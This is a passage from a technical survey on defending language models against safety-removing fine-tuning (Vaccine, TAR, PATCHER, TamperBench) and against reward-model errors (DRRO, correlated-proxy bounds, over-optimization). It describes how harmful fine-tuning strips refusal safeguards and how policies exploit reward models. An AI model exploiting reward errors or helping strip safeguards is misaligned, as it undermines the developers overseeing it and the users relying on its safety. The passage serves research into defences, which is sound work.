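2. Set $\varepsilon_k = \delta\,g_k/\|(g_1,\dots,g_K)\|$, so that the layers where a disturbance hurts most get the longest vectors.
3. Run the model again with these vectors added, and update the weights with the gradient of the resulting loss.

This is SAM's procedure applied to activations. The direction of the disturbance matters a lot. With $\delta = 2$, the model gave harmful answers to 49.0% of unseen harmful instructions after later fine-tuning and scored 93.6% on the new task. With random noise of variance 0.01 instead, it gave harmful answers to 53.6% and scored 69.6% on the new task.

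The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, mostly from a sentiment classification task, with different shares of harmful data mixed in.

| Safety training | Harmless data only | 5% harmful | 10% harmful | 20% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 48.6 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| Vaccine | 42.4 | 42.8 | 48.2 | 56.6 |

Vaccine's largest improvement over ordinary SFT is 9.8 points, at 5% harmful data, where it also lowers accuracy on the new task by 1.8 points. But Vaccine is already 6.2 points ahead after harmless fine-tuning, so part of its advantage seems to come from a safer starting point. Compared with harmless fine-tuning, 5% harmful data adds 4.0 points under ordinary SFT and only 0.4 under Vaccine. At 20%, the increase is 11.4 points under SFT and 14.2 under Vaccine, so Vaccine no longer slows the damage at that level.

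Vaccine also protects its training examples much better than new prompts. During later fine-tuning, the loss on the safety-training data rose from 0.0040 to 0.0437 with a negligible $\delta$ of 0.01, but only from 0.0051 to 0.0065 with $\delta = 2$. Yet the two models' rates of harmful answers to unseen instructions differed by only 5.4 points.

These experiments provide little evidence about harmless fine-tuning because it caused almost no loss of safety. The Vaccine model gave harmful answers 43.8% of the time before later fine-tuning and 42.4% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues also used SFT for the safety training and list the method's weak extension to RLHF as a limitation.

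### TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. Write $A(\theta)$ for the weights that result from a fine-tuning run $A$ starting at $\theta$. TAR then solves

$$\min_\theta\; c\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(A(\theta))\big] + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

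The first term, weighted by $c$, averages a safety loss over simulated runs. The second term preserves general ability by keeping the model's predictions and internal activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

The algorithm has two nested loops. The inner loop copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps on data that would undo the safeguard. The outer loop measures the safety loss on the copy and updates the original. An exact update would have to work out how a small change in the original weights affects all 64 steps, which is very expensive for a large model. TAR instead treats the displacement $v = A(\theta)-\theta$ as a constant:

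$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \alpha\big[c\,\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+v) + \nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\big]$$

SAM uses the same shortcut, except that its $v$ is a single gradient ascent step of fixed length. TAR also computes the safety loss at several points during each run to get more training signal from it.

TAR's results depend heavily on the choice of safety loss. For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues use the DPO loss, which is low when the fine-tuned copy still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. They also used TAR to keep models from relearning dangerous knowledge, and first tried to make the copy's training loss as high as possible. This failed because the original model learned to make the copy's loss spike during the first few steps, after which the copy recovered and learned the material anyway. Maximizing the copy's uncertainty about the next token instead blocked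 learning throughout the simulated run.

The strongest result concerns biosecurity questions with four options each. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5% correctly without a safeguard. Two earlier methods and two baselines that Tamirisa and colleagues designed for the comparison lowered this score, but after up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning the average was back between 61% and 66%. With TAR, the average after fine-tuning was 35.2%. TAR also lowered accuracy on questions about other subjects, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

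The refusal experiment is closer to the subject of this report, and its result is much weaker. After harmful fine-tuning, attacks succeeded on 63.9% of harmful requests with TAR and 72.5% with the ordinary chat model. Before any later fine-tuning, TAR lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability scored out of 10, from 8.1 to 6.3.

TAR's protection also depends on which fine-tuning runs it simulated during training. When Tamirisa and colleagues left out one kind of fine-tuning, biosecurity accuracy after that kind was 58.7%, compared with 29.7% when they included it. Outside researchers then found that the results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the training data. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a bug that made the test runs reuse data orders from the training runs. With the bug fixed, the protection was consistent for 500 steps but varied beyond that.

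### Longer simulations and outside tests

Later methods vary the same idea. Booster (2025) looks for weights that are insensitive to harmful data, and AntiDote (2025) trains a second network to produce harmful LoRA weights for the model to withstand. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a direct successor to TAR that simulates longer runs. It saves computation by using each displacement $v$ for many updates instead of one. With $v$ fixed, it minimizes

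$$a\,L(\theta+v) + (1-a)\,L(\theta)$$

where $L$ is the SFT loss on safe responses and $a$ sets the balance between safety after the simulated run and safety now.

The argument for longer runs is a bound on the error that comes from treating $v$ as a constant. If the real fine-tuning takes $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ and the simulation takes $T'$ steps, with $T' \le T$, the relative error of the gradient is at most about

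$$\eta\,\big(M_1T + M_2\,G\,(T-T')\big)$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ measure how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses change, respectively, and $G$ limits how large the harmful loss's gradient can be relative to the safe loss's. Simulating more steps shrinks the second term of the bound, but the first term remains even if the simulation is as long as the real run, so the bound can still be large for long fine-tuning. The bound also assumes that the simulation uses the same data and learning rate as the real run, which a developer can't know in advance.

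The table gives the percentage of HEx-PHI requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with after someone fine-tuned all its weights on one of three harmful datasets.

| Safety training | Harmful dataset 1 | Harmful dataset 2 | Harmful dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 58.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| Vaccine | 71.7 | 72.3 | 71.1 |
| Booster | 63.9 | 66.5 | 67.9 |
| TAR | 93.5 | 91.0 | 92.8 |
| PATCHER | 26.5 | 47.8 | 57.3 |

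PATCHER did best on every dataset, but its advantage over ordinary SFT shrank from 55% on the first dataset to 19% on the third. The reductions of 53% to 68% in the paper's abstract all come from the first dataset. Vaccine and TAR never beat ordinary SFT. That may partly reflect poor settings, because PATCHER's developers ran the older methods themselves, on a much smaller model than their original developers had used.

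*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing the model that TAR's developers had released, along with 20 others. It applied nine kinds of tampering and searched over 40 settings for each combination of model and method. For each of the 21 models, at least one kind of tampering raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. So TAR doesn't stop a determined attacker. But because *TamperBench* searched for the most harmful outcome, its results are a poor guide to ordinary fine-tuning, where nobody is trying to make the model harmful.

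### What each method has to assume

TAR needs examples of the fine-tuning it should resist, and it simulates that fine-tuning in every update. Vaccine needs only a size for the disturbance, and the max-min approach needs only a KL distance, whatever data the later user chooses. The KL ball is therefore the least demanding assumption in theory, but choosing either number still takes some trial fine-tuning. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose FRPO's $\lambda$ by fine-tuning on Alpaca and measuring what the model retained. Vaccine's $\delta$ also has to be tuned, because raising it from 2 to 10 lowered harmful answers from 49.0% to 44.2% but also lowered accuracy on the new task by 4.6 points.

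A clear advantage of simulation over a KL ball is that the displacement $v$ comes from actual gradient descent, so training concentrates on changes that fine-tuning makes easily. The KL ball includes changes regardless of how easily fine-tuning can make them. Vaccine's disturbances may include some that no single weight change could produce, because Vaccine picks new ones for every batch while fine-tuning applies the same $\Delta W$ to all prompts. However, TAR minimizes an average over the runs it has sampled and offers no guarantee for any others.

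For the problem that FRPO addresses, the natural simulation would use harmless data. One could fine-tune copies on Alpaca or GSM8K, let each copy answer the original prompts, and maximize

$$R(\pi_\theta) + c\,\mathbb{E}_A\big[R(\pi_{A(\theta)})\big]$$

This would optimize reward stability directly for the sampled recipes. It would also be a good baseline for FRPO, since it would show how much a method loses by replacing real fine-tuning with a distance. TAR and PATCHER don't serve as this baseline because both train mainly against harmful data and use safety-specific losses.

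### When resisting change is a failure

Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned the public TAR refusal model on ordinary data. On Alpaca, its training loss jumped at the start, while the FRPO model's loss stayed close to the GRPO model's. On GSM8K, the TAR model's StrongREJECT score, which measures harmful help, fell because the model gave hardly any help at all. Its helpfulness reward had also fallen, to about 0.1.

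Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute both results to adversarial training, which they say makes the model resist adaptation. The jump in loss is weak evidence for this, since Llama-3-derta, whose training targets jailbreaks, also showed one. The TAR model had also lost conversational ability before any later fine-tuning, so it may already have been worse at giving ordinary answers. The collapse on GSM8K is more serious because it occurred during an ordinary fine-tuning run that left the FRPO model with better mathematics scores.

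Tamirisa and colleagues had found the opposite with their knowledge-restricted models. After fine-tuning on economics texts, accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7% for the biosecurity version and from 58.6% to 62.8% for the chemistry version, while accuracy on questions about the dangerous knowledge stayed near chance. Some of that gain may come from recovering ability that TAR had removed. Tamirisa and colleagues also used a third of the learning rate that Sabbaghi and colleagues used on GSM8K, and a different kind of safeguard. TAR's loss of adaptability therefore probably depends on the version of TAR and the fine-tuning settings.

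Whether a model's collapse counts as success depends on who is fine-tuning it. An attacker who trains a model on weapons data gains nothing if the model becomes useless. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that outcome because they consider preserving the model's abilities the attacker's problem, though they concede that harmless users would then have to keep restricted material out of their own data. The tests by Hossain and colleagues similarly exclude tampering that lowers a model's general knowledge score by more than 10%. A model that broke down whenever anyone fine-tuned it would therefore look perfectly tamper-resistant on these tests.

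The same breakdown is a failure for a company that wants a better mathematics tutor. The company would switch to a model without the safeguard, and the protection would be lost anyway. Robustness to harmless fine-tuning is therefore useful only if the model still learns the new task and keeps its general abilities, as the FRPO model did in the GSM8K runs on Mistral.

### Protection during the later fine-tuning

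The opposite division of labor leaves the base policy as it is and puts the protection into the later training. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, do this with a KL penalty whose strength depends on how dangerous the current training batch looks. With $Q$ as the policy being fine-tuned and $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ as a fixed safe reference, naturally the base policy, the loss is

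$$(1-\beta_t)\,L_{\text{SFT}} + \beta_t\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{safe}}), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s_t$$

where $s_t$ is an estimate of risk between 0 and 1. If $\beta_{\min}$ is 0.1 and $\beta_{\max}$ is 0.9, a batch with a risk of 0.05 gives the penalty a weight of 0.14, and a batch with a risk of 0.9 gives it 0.82. The model then learns freely from the first batch and hardly at all from the second.

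Goel and colleagues estimate the risk in two ways. A simple linear classifier uses the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answers, and a separate language model rates the answers for harmfulness. The classifier takes little compute to run, while the separate model can catch problems that appear only in the answers.

They fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes. Ordinary SFT raised the rate of successful harmful requests to about 97% for all five. With the adaptive penalty, the rate ended between 1.7% and 9.1%, close to the original 0.3% to 8.7%. A Vaccine model fine-tuned with ordinary SFT reached 86% to 89%. But constrained SFT, an earlier method that doesn't adjust to risk, kept the rate between 4.3% and 14.0%, so adapting the penalty accounts for only a small part of the improvement. When all the data are harmful,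 a method can also do well by learning almost nothing.

Harmless data are a harder test of the idea. Goel and colleagues report that their method also preserves safety on such data, with competitive results on Alpaca and GSM8K. But an accurate risk estimate should be close to zero on a batch of arithmetic problems, which reduces the method to a fixed KL penalty of strength $\beta_{\min}$. If general drift causes most of the damage, as experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest, the model's safety then depends mainly on $\beta_{\min}$. The penalty also measures drift on the fine-tuning prompts, so it can miss a change that affects only dangerous requests.

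A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can apply such a penalty to every job and adjust its strength without repeating the safety training. Like replay, though, the penalty works only if whoever does the fine-tuning uses it, and Hossain and colleagues point out that developers cannot enforce this once the weights are public.

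## Robustness to errors in the reward model and to new prompts

The methods described so far let the policy, its weights or its later training data vary, but they keep the reward function fixed. In RLHF that function is usually a learned estimate. If $r$ is the learned reward and $r^*$ is the score that people would really give, the true reward of a downstream policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r^*] = \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \mathbb{E}_Q[r^*-r]$$

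The max-min approach protects only the first term. Fine-tuning can leave that term unchanged while the second falls, because the fine-tuned policy may write responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a model fine-tuned on sales transcripts might start answering medical questions in a smooth, confident tone that the reward model scores too highly. The reward-KL curve would then stay flat even though the answers had become worse.

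During RLHF itself, an underestimated reward can affect FRPO's update more than an overestimated one. Before the jackknife, no coefficient in the update exceeds $\lambda$, so FRPO reinforces an overrated response only a little. But a good response that wrongly scores near zero can receive most of the weight in its group, and FRPO then pushes its probability down strongly.

### How reward error grows with drift

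Write $h = |r - r^*|$ for the size of the error on a single response. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, bound its average with the Donsker-Varadhan formula, which is the identity behind the entropic objective with the signs reversed. For each prompt and any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[h] \;\le\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{h/\lambda}\big]$$

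Suppose the reward model is off by 1 on 1% of the reference policy's responses and exact on the rest. As with the policy that fails 1% of the time, the share of wrong scores can rise to 16% when the policy has moved 0.3 nats from the reference, and to 100% at 4.6 nats. A reward model that is 99% accurate on its test set may therefore be useless for a policy that has moved a few nats per response.

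A policy that exploits the reward model's errors moves towards the worst case, though it need not reach it. The result is usually called *over-optimization*. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which the learned reward kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the score from a stronger "gold" reward model first rose and then fell.

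### Minimizing the worst regret

Wang and colleagues respond by treating the reward as uncertain. They consider a set of probability distributions over reward functions within a given Wasserstein distance of the learned reward. (Wasserstein distance measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another.) Only the average reward of each response matters, so this reduces to letting an adversary change the scores of all possible responses to each prompt by a total of at most $\delta$.

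An ordinary max-min objective would maximize the lowest expected reward over this set. Wang and colleagues call this DRO, for distributionally robust optimization, and consider it too cautious. Their own method, distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO), minimizes the worst *regret*, which is how much better the best policy would have done under the same changed scores:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\|s-r\|_1\le\delta}\;\Big[\max_i s_i - \sum_i \pi_i s_i\Big]$$

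Here $\pi_i$ is the probability of response $i$ and $s_i$ is its changed score. The worst case has a closed form, in which the adversary uses the whole budget to raise the score of the single response with the highest $r_i - \delta\pi_i$. This response has a good score, but the policy rarely gives it.

In an example with three possible responses, the learned scores are 1, 0.8 and 0.2, and the adversary has a budget of 0.5 for changing them. A policy that always gives the first response has a worst-case regret of 0.3, because the adversary can raise the second score to 1.3. DRRO gives the first response with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, which lowers the worst-case regret to 0.21. DRO splits the probability evenly between the two, because its adversary lowers the score of whichever response is most likely. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks responses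 correctly, even if the scores themselves are wrong, DRRO gets at least as much true reward as DRO.

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the algorithm works with GRPO's groups of sampled responses. It adds a bonus to each response, and the bonus is larger for responses with high scores and low probabilities. The budget grows with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, as the bound on reward error suggests. The rest of the algorithm is GRPO without a KL penalty in the objective.

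Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using a small reward model for training and a larger one as the gold evaluator. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of comparisons. The table gives the highest gold reward that each method reached, averaged over five seeds, with the learned reward and the KL divergence at that point. Both rewards are reported as improvements over the initial policy.

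| Method | Peak gold reward | Learned reward at peak | KL at peak, nats per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Ensemble, minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| DRRO, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| DRRO, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

The full version of DRRO did best, but the simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to a single response and keeps the budget fixed, did worse than GRPO. The improvement therefore depends on the refinements as well as the regret objective. DRO's low score is weak evidence against it. With a budget of zero, DRO would be the same as GRPO, so its budget was probably too large. The ensemble method, which averages several reward models and subtracts their disagreement, also did worse than GRPO, as did three other published remedies. These results may reflect tuning more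 than the methods themselves. Wang and colleagues tuned DRRO's settings with the gold evaluator, which is itself only a reward model and not a group of people.

### All rewards with a given correlation

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) allow much larger errors. They assume only that the true reward has a correlation of $c$ with the learned reward, or *proxy*, on the reference policy's behavior. The true reward can be anything on responses the reference policy never gives. Their objective maximizes the lowest expected reward over all reward functions with that correlation.

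Its closed form is easiest to see by splitting the true reward into two parts. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Any reward in the set is then

$$R = c\,R_{\text{proxy}} + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;U$$

where $U$ is uncorrelated with the proxy and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The adversary chooses $U$ to be as low as possible on the responses that the new policy gives more often. How low it can go depends on the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$, the variance under the reference policy of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The part of this variance that the proxy explains is unavailable to $U$, which leaves

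$$\max_\pi\; c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{proxy}}] - \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{proxy}}]^2}$$

An earlier method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), subtracts a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward. The new objective penalizes only drift that doesn't directly raise the proxy.

If the true reward is in the set, the objective is a lower bound on the true improvement over the reference policy. The bound is positive only if the gain in proxy reward is larger than $\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}$. With $c = 0.4$, the value that Liu and colleagues selected for their language-model experiment, and a gain of one standard deviation, $\chi^2$ can be at most 1.19. If we treat a whole response as one action, that limits the KL divergence to about 0.78 nats, since KL is never more than $\log(1+\chi^2)$. The policies in the table above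 are about 30 nats from the reference policy, and $\chi^2$ is at least $10^{11}$ even for the closest one, so the bound does not guarantee that they improve on the reference policy.

To train on the objective, Liu and colleagues fit a second network, a *discriminator*, to distinguish the current policy's behavior from the reference policy's. They used its output to estimate the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and from that $\chi^2$, then updated the policy with PPO. They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a small gridworld and RLHF. In the RLHF test, a 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model served as a substitute for the true reward. The method had a higher worst-case reward than ORPO and was competitive with it on the true reward.

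A method that optimizes the worst-case reward should score higher on it, so the true reward is the more informative result. ORPO also became more robust when it got the same, more thorough discriminator training, so part of the improvement came from that training. Liu and colleagues had to exclude from the worst-case score any responses that the reference policy never gives, and report their frequency separately. They also have no principled way to choose $c$, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward.

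### Correcting the reward model

Another approach is to try to keep the reward model accurate for the current policy instead of guarding against errors. Off-policy correction is a standard statistical method for doing this without new data, by giving more weight to old samples that the current policy would be likely to produce. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama apply it to reward models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

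Reweighting in general works only while the old data still resemble the new responses. Suppose the current policy writes only responses of a kind that the old policy would have written once in a hundred tries, which puts it 4.6 nats away. Of 100,000 comparisons between two of the old policy's responses, only about ten will contain two responses of the new kind. At 30 nats there will almost certainly be none, so the developer has to collect new comparisons. Later fine-tuning adds another problem, because the weights depend on the current policy and the developer of the base policy doesn't know what $Q$ will be.

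Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, keep the estimated reward $r(x,y)$ and subtract a penalty $\kappa(x,y)$ that is larger for responses the data support poorly. They assume that the true reward of each response differs from its estimate by at most $\kappa(x,y)$, so the worst case is $r(x,y) - \kappa(x,y)$ for every policy. They calculate $\kappa$ from the network of comparisons, so a response that annotators rarely compared with others gets a large penalty.

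In a gridworld with risky and safe actions, this raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609 and cut constraint violations by 73%. The method is hard to apply to language models because annotators seldom see the same response twice, which leaves the network of comparisons almost empty. Ahmed and colleagues used a different measure of uncertainty in their test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, based on how clearly the model preferred one response to the other. Accuracy at predicting preferences stayed at 58%.

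### New prompts

A reward model and a policy can also fail because users ask different questions from the ones in training. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, address this in work that later became an ICML 2026 paper. Their uncertainty set contains every distribution $D$ within a total variation distance $\rho$ of the training distribution $D_0$, and the policy objective is

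$$\max_\pi\;\min_{D:\,\mathrm{TV}(D,D_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

They train the reward model in the same way, minimizing the largest prediction loss over the set instead of the average loss. Each step draws a batch, finds the allowed example weights that give the largest loss, and updates the network with the weighted gradient. In a batch of ten with $\rho = 0.2$, the two easiest examples lose all their weight and the hardest one goes from 10% to 30%. With $\rho = 1$, the hardest example gets all the weight.

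The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether it prefers the better of two responses, rose from 71.8% to 74.7% with $\rho = 0.4$. Almost all of the gain came from the reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 65.2% to 76.3%. The reasoning gain came from a single subset, where the ordinary reward model did no better than guessing (47.7%) and the model with $\rho = 0.4$ reached 71.1%. Average accuracy on the other six reasoning subsets fell slightly.

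To train policies, Mandal and colleagues used PPO with reweighted rewards. With $\rho = 0.6$, on tests with unfamiliar prompts, the HHH Alignment score rose from 66.2 to 69.0 and the MT-Bench score stayed at 59.8. The score on held-out data from the training distribution also rose, from 59.3 to 61.1. Optimizing for the worst shift would normally lower performance slightly when no shift occurs, so some of the benefit may come from extra training on hard examples. The robust policies were also trained with robust reward models, so these results don't show how much each stage contributed.

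### Where the logarithm goes

Mandal and colleagues use total variation, but a KL ball over prompts makes the comparison with the max-min approach clearer. Write $R(x)$ for the policy's average reward on prompt $x$. By the same duality argument as for policies, the entropic objective for new prompts is

$$-\lambda\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[e^{-R(x)/\lambda}\big]$$

while the objective for later changes to the policy is

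$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\Big]$$

In the objective for new prompts, the logarithm is outside the average over prompts, so prompts with low average rewards get the most weight. In the objective for later policy changes, the logarithm is inside that average, so every prompt keeps its normal weight, and the lowest-scoring responses to each prompt get the most weight.

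Suppose there are two equally common prompts. Every response to prompt A earns 0.5. Responses to prompt B earn 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. A developer can either raise every response to A to 0.6 or remove the failures on B. Both changes raise the mean reward by 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the objectives are:

| Policy | Mean reward | Log outside (new prompts) | Log inside (later policy changes) |
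|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| A improved | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| B's failures removed | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Suppose a model's responses to prompt A are all equally mediocre, while some of its responses to prompt B fail. Improving the responses to A would make the model more robust to new prompts, because users might start asking A more often. Fine-tuning might make the failures on B more common, so removing them would make the model more robust to later policy changes. FRPO targets policy changes, so it gives no special protection to prompts like A.

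A KL ball over prompt-response pairs would cover both kinds of change, with a single logarithm outside the averages over prompts and responses. The algorithm of Mandal and colleagues may already do something similar unintentionally, because it chooses the weights from one sampled response per prompt. Those weights don't distinguish a hard prompt from an easy one with an unlucky response.

### When a small change in reward makes the policy jump

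Even tiny reward errors can matter. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, studies how the optimal policy depends on the reward function. The policy can change abruptly even though the highest achievable reward always changes smoothly. If two responses tie for the highest reward, an arbitrarily small bonus for one makes it the only optimal choice, and a policy that used to give the other has to switch completely. If the policy spread its probability evenly over $m$ tied responses, a fraction $(m-1)/m$ of that probability moves to the response with the bonus.

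Ties are common when the reward depends only on the final answer, because short and long correct solutions then get the same reward. Xu uses this to explain why a small length penalty can change a model's style abruptly. The entropic objective doesn't break such ties, because it depends only on the distribution of rewards. A robust policy could therefore switch between tied solutions without changing its robust reward, even if people strongly prefer one of them.

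Adding a bonus for entropy, with strength $\alpha$, makes the optimal policy change smoothly. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the policy's total variation distance from its old version is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which later rewards are discounted. The bound grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, which is a problem because RLHF usually doesn't discount. If we treat a whole response as one action, we can set $\gamma$ to 0. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a bonus of 0.001 for one of two tied responses then raises its probability only from 50% to 50.25%.

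The usual KL penalty has a similar effect, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$. At the optimum, a bonus of 0.001 multiplies a response's odds by $e^{0.001/\beta}$, which is about 1.01 if $\beta = 0.1$ but about 22,000 if $\beta = 10^{-4}$, the value Sabbaghi and colleagues used in mathematics. Real training stops well before the optimum, and its result depends on where it started, so a model's behavior usually changes less abruptly than the theorem suggests.

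### Uncertain policies and uncertain rewards together

None of the proposals above lets an adversary change both the reward and the trained policy. Wang and colleagues come closest in part of their theory, which combines a set of possible rewards with a limit on how far a policy may move from its starting point. But the limit applies to the policy they train and the policies they compare it with, not to changes someone else might make later. No experiment in their paper, or in the work on correlated proxies and new prompts, includes fine-tuning the resulting model on a further task.

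One can't simply chain the separate guarantees either. A KL ball limits average drift, but the correlated-proxy bound depends on $\chi^2$, which can be very large even inside a small KL ball. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a type of response from $e^{-20}$ to 0.1, the KL divergence is only about 1.7 nats, while $\chi^2$ is almost 5 million.

The intervals of Ahmed and colleagues do combine neatly with the max-min approach. Since the worst reward in each interval is $r - \kappa$ whatever the policy, the joint worst case satisfies

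$$\inf_{Q}\;\inf_{|r'-r|\le\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r'] \;\ge\; -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,e^{-(r-\kappa)/\lambda}\Big] - \lambda\rho$$

for every $Q$ in the KL ball. FRPO could optimize this without any other change by subtracting $\kappa$ from each score. At $\lambda = 0.2$, an uncertainty of 0.5 would give a response about 12 times as much weight in the exponential average, so FRPO would train against responses with doubtful scores as if they were bad ones.

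Such a method would need estimates of $\kappa$ that differ between responses, since subtracting the same amount from every score changes nothing. The disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is an obvious candidate, but models trained on the same comparisons can share the same errors. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the ensemble that subtracted its disagreement also reached a lower gold reward than plain GRPO, so such a penalty could easily lose more quality than it protects.

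## Computational cost compared with PPO and GRPO

Sabbaghi and colleagues claim that FRPO needs no more computation than GRPO. This is true of a training step, with one exception, but it leaves out the computation needed to find a good $\lambda$. They report no training times for FRPO, GRPO or GRPO with SAM, so the comparison of these methods below uses operation counts.

### One batch, counted in forward passes

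Consistent assumptions make the costs comparable. In this hypothetical example, a batch has 16 prompts with eight responses each, or 128 responses of 200 tokens. The policy, the reference policy, the reward model and PPO's critic each have 7 billion weights. Training changes all the weights of the policy and the critic, with one update per batch. The cost estimates exclude prompt tokens.

The unit of computation is a forward pass over one response. A backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the two together count as 3 units. Sampling a response takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass but is much slower because the model must produce the tokens one at a time.

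| Method | Sampling | Scoring | Reference policy | Gradients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 128 | 128 | 128 | 384 | 768 |
| FRPO | 128 | 128 | 128 | 384 | 768 |
| PPO | 128 | 128 | 128 | 768 | 1,152 |
| GRPO with SAM, same responses | 128 | 128 | 128 | 768 | 1,152 |
| GRPO with SAM, new responses | 256 | 256 | 256 | 768 | 1,536 |

PPO uses 50% more compute than GRPO here because it trains the critic as well as the policy. The comparison is slightly unfair to PPO, which doesn't need multiple responses per prompt and could generate the same 128 responses from 128 different prompts.

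The critic matters more for memory. With AdamW and 16-bit arithmetic, a model in training typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, for the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages, while a frozen model takes 2. GRPO and FRPO then need about 140 GB for one model in training and two frozen ones, and PPO needs about 252 GB. (Both figures leave out the activations.)

LoRA shrinks this difference. Only the small added matrices need gradients and running averages, and switching those matrices off recovers the reference policy, so no second copy of the model is needed. Computing a gradient also takes closer to 2 units than 3. Sabbaghi and colleagues used LoRA for all their reinforcement learning, on eight H200 GPUs, so a critic would have required fewer resources than the table suggests.

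The safety training required more scoring than the table shows. Each response to a harmful prompt went to both OpenAI's moderation service and the StrongREJECT judge, so the 32,000 responses in a Mistral run needed about 48,000 scores. In mathematics, a program checks the answer, so scoring takes almost no computation. In both settings, scoring takes the same amount of computation for GRPO and FRPO.

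### What FRPO adds to a GRPO step

FRPO uses the responses, rewards and probability ratios that GRPO already has. Its jackknife correction requires a leave-one-out estimate of the partition function for each response, which sounds expensive but follows from the estimate for the whole group:

$$\hat Z_{-j} = \frac{G\,\hat Z - w_j\,\bar u_j}{G-1}$$

In the earlier group of four, the weights at $\lambda = 0.2$ add up to about 21.6, and the worst response contributes 20.1. Leaving it out gives a mean of $(21.6-20.1)/3 = 0.5$ for the other three. For a group of eight, the exponentials, divisions and logarithms take roughly fifty operations in total, while a single forward pass over a 200-token response takes about 2.8 trillion.

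The backward pass takes no more compute either, because the extra terms only change the coefficient that multiplies each response's gradient. Sabbaghi and colleagues also trained FRPO and GRPO for the same number of passes over the data, so FRPO didn't need more training steps.

The exception is when a group doesn't fit into GPU memory at once. GRPO's objective is a sum over responses, so one can process them in small portions and add up the gradients. FRPO takes the logarithm of a sum, so each response's coefficient depends on the current probability ratios of the whole group. This doesn't matter for the first update on a batch, because all the ratios are 1 and the coefficients depend only on the rewards. Later updates on the same batch require either enough memory for the whole group or an extra forward pass to get the ratios first, which adds about a third to the compute needed for the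 gradient. Sabbaghi and colleagues don't discuss this case.

### SAM when sampling takes most of the time

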